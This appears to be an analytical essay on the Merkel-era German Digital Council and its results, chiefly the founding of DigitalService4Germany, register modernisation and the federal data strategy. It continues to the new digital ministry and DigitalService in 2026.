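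Kaiser said the council had wanted to change how federal ministries acquired software. Officials wrote a long specification, put the job out to tender and hired a private company to build the product. They therefore had to decide what users needed before anyone had tried it. If they guessed wrong, the contractor could meet every point of the specification and still deliver something people found useless. The contractor also kept the knowledge gained from the work, so the government learned little from one project to the next.

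An in-house team can work in smaller steps. It starts from an assumption about what people need, builds the simplest version that works, watches officials or citizens use it, and corrects whatever causes them trouble. A private company can also work this way, but not easily if its contract specifies the functions in advance. The council proposed that the federal government should have such a team, as Britain already did with its Government Digital Service.

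One of DigitalService's first products was a tax tool for pensioners, which Christina Lang, the company's chief executive, described in a trade supplement (Lang (2021)). Six people built it with the finance ministry in a little over six months, drawing on more than 50 hours of interviews. Pensioners said they feared making mistakes and felt unsure online. The team tested the website with users every month and gave it navigation that deliberately looks unlike that of an ordinary website, which officials would probably not have thought to specify. Pensioners filed more than 500 tax returns with the tool in its first weeks, a respectable start but a tiny number for a country of Germany's size.

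The government built the company from a private non-profit group that had started Tech4Germany in 2018. The programme placed young software specialists in federal ministries for three months, and Merkel's chief of staff, Helge Braun, became its patron that year. The group became a small company, 4Germany, in August 2019. According to Lang, the Chancellery decided in 2020 to set up a German digital service based on foreign models, "supported by" the council's recommendations, and after long talks chose 4Germany as its core.

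The Chancellery applied to the finance ministry for permission on 24 March 2020 and received it on 12 August. The federal government took over the company that September, and its June 2021 answer to the Greens gives 21 October as the founding date (Bundesregierung, 2021). That date was about 14 weeks later than planned. Kaiser and Madisch, who had helped with the founding, were probably thinking of this delay, among others, when they spoke of slowness.

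Several people connected with DigitalService4Germany have credited the council, to varying degrees. In the questions printed with the Bundesregierung's *DigitalService4Germany GmbH als bundeseigene Software-Agentur* (2020), the AfD wrote, citing *Tagesspiegel*, that the company was founded on the council's advice. The government neither confirmed nor denied this in its answers. The company's first annual management report, *Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2020* (2021), first gives four reasons of the government's own: speed, less dependence on contractors, better recruitment and the federal level's role as a model for other authorities. It then adds that a federally owned company was "also" a recommendation of the Digital Council.

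The council seems to have been one influence among several. Braun had supported the fellowships for two years, the foreign models were well known, and the government could take over a working team. The council probably gave the Chancellery another argument for making the team permanent and for setting it up as a company rather than a unit inside a ministry.

Because the company is wholly owned by the federal government and works only for public bodies, a ministry can hire it without a tender if it is the most economical choice. The finance ministry also let the company pay its developers, but not its administrative staff, more than the public-service scale allows.

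In September 2020 the Regulatory Control Council, another of the Chancellery's advisory bodies, instead recommended joining the new company's work with that of a Digital Innovation Team in the interior ministry, to create a permanent core of expertise. The federal government kept them apart, arguing that a public authority could not achieve the company's aims as well or as cheaply. The finance ministry had approved the company a month before the recommendation appeared, so the decision should not be counted as a win for the Digital Council over the better-funded Regulatory Control Council.

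DigitalService is the most tangible of the three results and the one in which council members had the most visible part. The Chancellery planned to give it €9.5 million between 2020 and the end of 2022, after which ministries were to fund it by paying for its projects. In June 2021 it was still small, with four projects and 33 employees, 18 of whom developed products. Besides the tax tool, the projects were a platform on which public health offices could share knowledge during the pandemic, research into why so few people used the online function of their identity cards, and the groundwork for a free portal of federal law.

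### Workshops for state secretaries

Most state secretaries had risen through a system in which people plan a project fully before starting it. Those who did not understand why a software team wants to test a half-finished product were likely to stop the test. Kaiser said that the council proposed workshops for state secretaries at its first session and that these took place. As an entrepreneur, she found that even this had taken quite a while and been quite difficult.

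She did not say which members ran the workshops, and nobody else is an obvious candidate for the credit. Merkel partly confirmed the account in March 2019, when she was asked on the federal government's podcast which of the council's proposals the government had already put into practice. She said the council had helped prepare staff for new working methods, taken on some of the training and advised on modern recruitment, but she did not mention state secretaries in particular.

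The council can therefore most easily claim sole credit for the workshops, but they are also its smallest result. It is unclear how many state secretaries attended or what they did differently afterwards. A workshop is not a political measure, so it would pass the government's test only if it had changed a later decision.

More came of the recruitment proposals, although neither Kaiser nor Madisch mentioned them in 2021. The federal government wrote in its June 2021 answer that the Digital Cabinet had regularly discussed the council's proposals and started their implementation. It gave the example of PersDiV, a working group of all the ministries on staff for the digital administration. The government expected about 40 per cent of federal officials to retire and needed people with digital skills to replace them. The group's work also led the government to create a digital academy for federal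 staff.

This is better evidence than the members' recollections. In 2019 Merkel named recruitment as a subject of the council's advice, and two years later the government itself connected that advice with a decision by ministers. "Regularly" may be a slight overstatement, since the Digital Cabinet met only six times during the whole term, not counting two cabinet retreats.

### Register modernisation

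German public offices keep separate registers, and Kaiser gave the example of a youth welfare office that does not know what data the citizens' office holds. People therefore have to carry proof from one office to another. To fetch a record directly, an official must be certain that entries in two registers belong to the same person. Neither a name nor a date of birth is enough, because many people share the same one, and some people change their names.

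A common identifier solves this by giving each person one number, which every participating register stores alongside its own data. The youth welfare office sends the number with its request, and the other office looks up the matching record and returns what the law allows. This links the registers without merging them into one giant database.

Under the register modernisation law (Registermodernisierungsgesetz) of 28 March 2021, that identifier is the tax identification number, which residents of Germany already had. The choice was controversial because a number that helps offices find the right record also makes it easier to assemble a full profile of someone. Parliament therefore provided for an online "data cockpit" where people can see which offices have exchanged their data.

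Kaiser did not say exactly what Parycek proposed when he pushed the subject forward for the council, and it is unknown whether the council favoured the tax number or another identifier.

Many others also wanted the reform. The Regulatory Control Council had called for modernised registers in a 2017 report, before the Digital Council existed. The German Data Forum (RatSWD), which advises the government on data for research, argued for better identity management in the population registers because Germany was behind other countries in using registers for its census. The 2020 pandemic economic package provided €300 million for registers, alongside about €3 billion for putting public services online, according to an AfD inquiry published by the Deutscher Bundestag (2020) that summarised the annual report of the government's independent economic advisers.

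The council is very unlikely to have been decisive, because the reform had many other supporters and required a law. Parycek may well have improved the plan or kept the Chancellery interested in it. In June 2021 the government listed both the law and DigitalService among the successes of digital policy under Braun, but did not mention the council in connection with either.

After the law passed, offices still had to add the number to their registers and build the connections between them, so in 2021 Kaiser could not yet point to a parent who had been spared filling in a form. She was applying for a childcare voucher herself at the time. She had filled in the application online, printed it and posted it, and nothing had happened since.

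### The data strategy

Neither guest on the podcast credited the council with the government's data strategy, although the council had a better chance of influencing it than it had with the AI strategy, because the government had plenty of time to take up its advice. The Bundesregierung (2019) published key points for the data strategy on 18 November 2019, nearly eight months after the council's planned session on data. The cabinet adopted the full text, *Data Strategy of the Federal German Government* (Bundesregierung, 2021), on 27 January 2021.

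The strategy's content also fits Merkel's wish for the council to reconcile its focus on data for AI with personal rights. In it, the government aimed to increase the use of data in business, research and administration while keeping Europe's standard of data protection. But almost any German government would have described the problem in these terms, and the Data Ethics Commission was working on it at the same time. The version sent to parliament cites the commission's report in its opening pages but does not mention the Digital Council there (Bundesregierung, 2021). The council very probably gave advice on data, but it is not clear that any particular measure came from it.

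The strategy had a fairly good reception. In February 2021, Heckmann (2021) wrote of a shift towards a more open and experimental administration, and quoted Ingo Dachwitz of netzpolitik.org, who thought that sensibly carrying out even half of the strategy would be a huge advance. That June, the government reported that over 70 per cent of the measures were under way and around 5 per cent were complete.

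### A friendly verdict and some less friendly ones

Kaiser and Madisch agreed the government had listened. Kaiser said ministers had kept asking questions until they understood everything, and that more had happened than she expected. Madisch thought the government could and should move faster. Both mainly blamed attitudes. Madisch said Germany lacked a culture that accepts failure, and Kaiser complained that Germans would rather do nothing than accept an imperfect solution. She had recently heard someone object to online booking of doctors' appointments because old people could not use it, even though they could still book by phone.

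Madisch hoped that in ten years people would say the council had laid the foundations for much of Germany's digitalisation. He compared the process to exponential growth, which is slow at first. He may be right, but any government could use the same comparison to excuse slow progress.

The two were speaking on the government's own podcast, and Kaiser had a further reason to be favourable because she sat on the supervisory board of DigitalService, the company she was assessing. The host mentioned her role on the board, which had first met in February 2021. Parycek was also a member, and in March 2022 Kaiser joined the company's management as chief product officer, as DigitalService (2022) announced. Companies naturally recruit people who fought for them, but this means that Kaiser and Parycek are not neutral witnesses to DigitalService's success.

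Assessments from outside the government were less favourable. In July 2021, Bitkom (2021) counted 64 of the 135 concrete digital projects in the coalition agreement as finished, 47 as partly finished and 24 as not done or not done sufficiently. A month earlier, the government had reported that over 90 per cent of the steps in its own digital implementation strategy were under way or complete. The two figures cover different lists, but much of the gap is probably due to the government counting steps still under way as successes.

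Bitkom concluded that Germany too often acted slowly and timidly in digital policy. The association represents companies that profit from public spending on technology, so it also has an interest in the matter. But the economic advisers had reached a similar view a few months earlier. According to the AfD's summary in the Bundestag inquiry, the advisers ranked Germany 21st of 28 European countries in digital administration, the field in which the council had worked hardest.

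It would be unfair to blame ten part-time advisers for that ranking, which came too early to reflect DigitalService or the register law. But it does suggest that the council's successes were small compared with the problem. 4Germany wrote in its report for 2020, published by DigitalService4Germany, that politicians already knew what was wrong but still had trouble putting the remedies into practice. More advice was not going to solve that, though the council had also done something more practical by helping to found a software company.

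### The end of the council

The members' appointments ended with the parliamentary term in autumn 2021. When the podcast's host asked whether Germany would need another Digital Council, Madisch avoided a direct answer. He said that the members had started most of what they came to do, that the work had to continue, and that someone should consider which structure would suit it best. When the Greens asked in June about changes to the organisation of digital policy, the government left any changes to its successor. It is unclear whether anyone in the Chancellery seriously considered a second council.

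Olaf Scholz became chancellor on 8 December 2021 and rearranged digital responsibilities the same day. According to the CDU and CSU's questions, printed with the government's answer (Bundesregierung, 2022), he renamed the transport ministry the Ministry for Digital and Transport, but moved its responsibility for computer games to the economy ministry. The Chancellery also had to give up some responsibilities. Bitkom was still asking for a proper digital ministry.

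The council had reached the government only through the Chancellery, so a new council there would have been able to do less. Responsibility for DigitalService also moved from the Chancellery to the interior ministry in September 2022. That December, DigitalService (2022) announced a new supervisory board that included a member of parliament for the first time, the Green politician Tabea Rößner.

### An advisory board that published its criticism

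The nearest thing to a successor was an advisory board that the Ministry for Digital and Transport set up in 2022 for the government's new digital strategy. The new board dealt only with that strategy and how the government was carrying it out, whereas the Digital Council could raise almost any subject related to digital change. The new board also worked with a single ministry rather than the chancellor's office, so its members presumably had less chance of winning over a whole cabinet.

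The board bluntly criticized the government in its final report, which it published together with DigitalService. It found that the government had never clearly defined what a flagship project was or how it chose them, and was pursuing digital measures without an overall goal or a binding plan. The report's main recommendation was that Germany needed a real digital strategy with a bold aim and clear priorities.

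The members of the Digital Council may have been just as harsh with Merkel, but outsiders cannot check. The later board also included Julia Kloiber, whom DigitalService's supervisory board counted as its representative of civil society. Critics had said the Digital Council lacked such a person. The later board's published report lets anyone compare its advice with what the government did next. It does not prove that the board had more influence, and the criticism in it suggests that the government had not followed the board's advice closely.

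### The digital ministry and DigitalService in 2026

Germany finally created a separate ministry for digitalisation and state modernisation in May 2025, under Chancellor Friedrich Merz. GovInsider's *GovMesh Digest* reported that the ministry has its own budget and can set and enforce standards at the federal level, with help from bodies such as DigitalService. Earlier ministers responsible for modernising the state had no such budget. The ministry is meant to be a "strong implementer" as well as a coordinator, although early commentators expected consolidating data policy to take longer.

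DigitalService has outlasted the council and two governments. The federal government still owns all of it, and it now employs over 250 people, according to DigitalService's *Ressources for Journalists & Media*. It advises on digital administration, as the council did, and helps officials apply a common standard for digital public services. On 1 December 2026 it scheduled a public question session on that standard with Martin Jordan, its head of design, who came from Britain's Government Digital Service in 2022 (DigitalService).

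In December 2020, when DigitalService had 17 employees, the AfD doubted that such a small company could achieve much and pointed out that the British service had over 800 staff and its Danish counterpart over 300. Six years later, DigitalService still has fewer staff than either had then.
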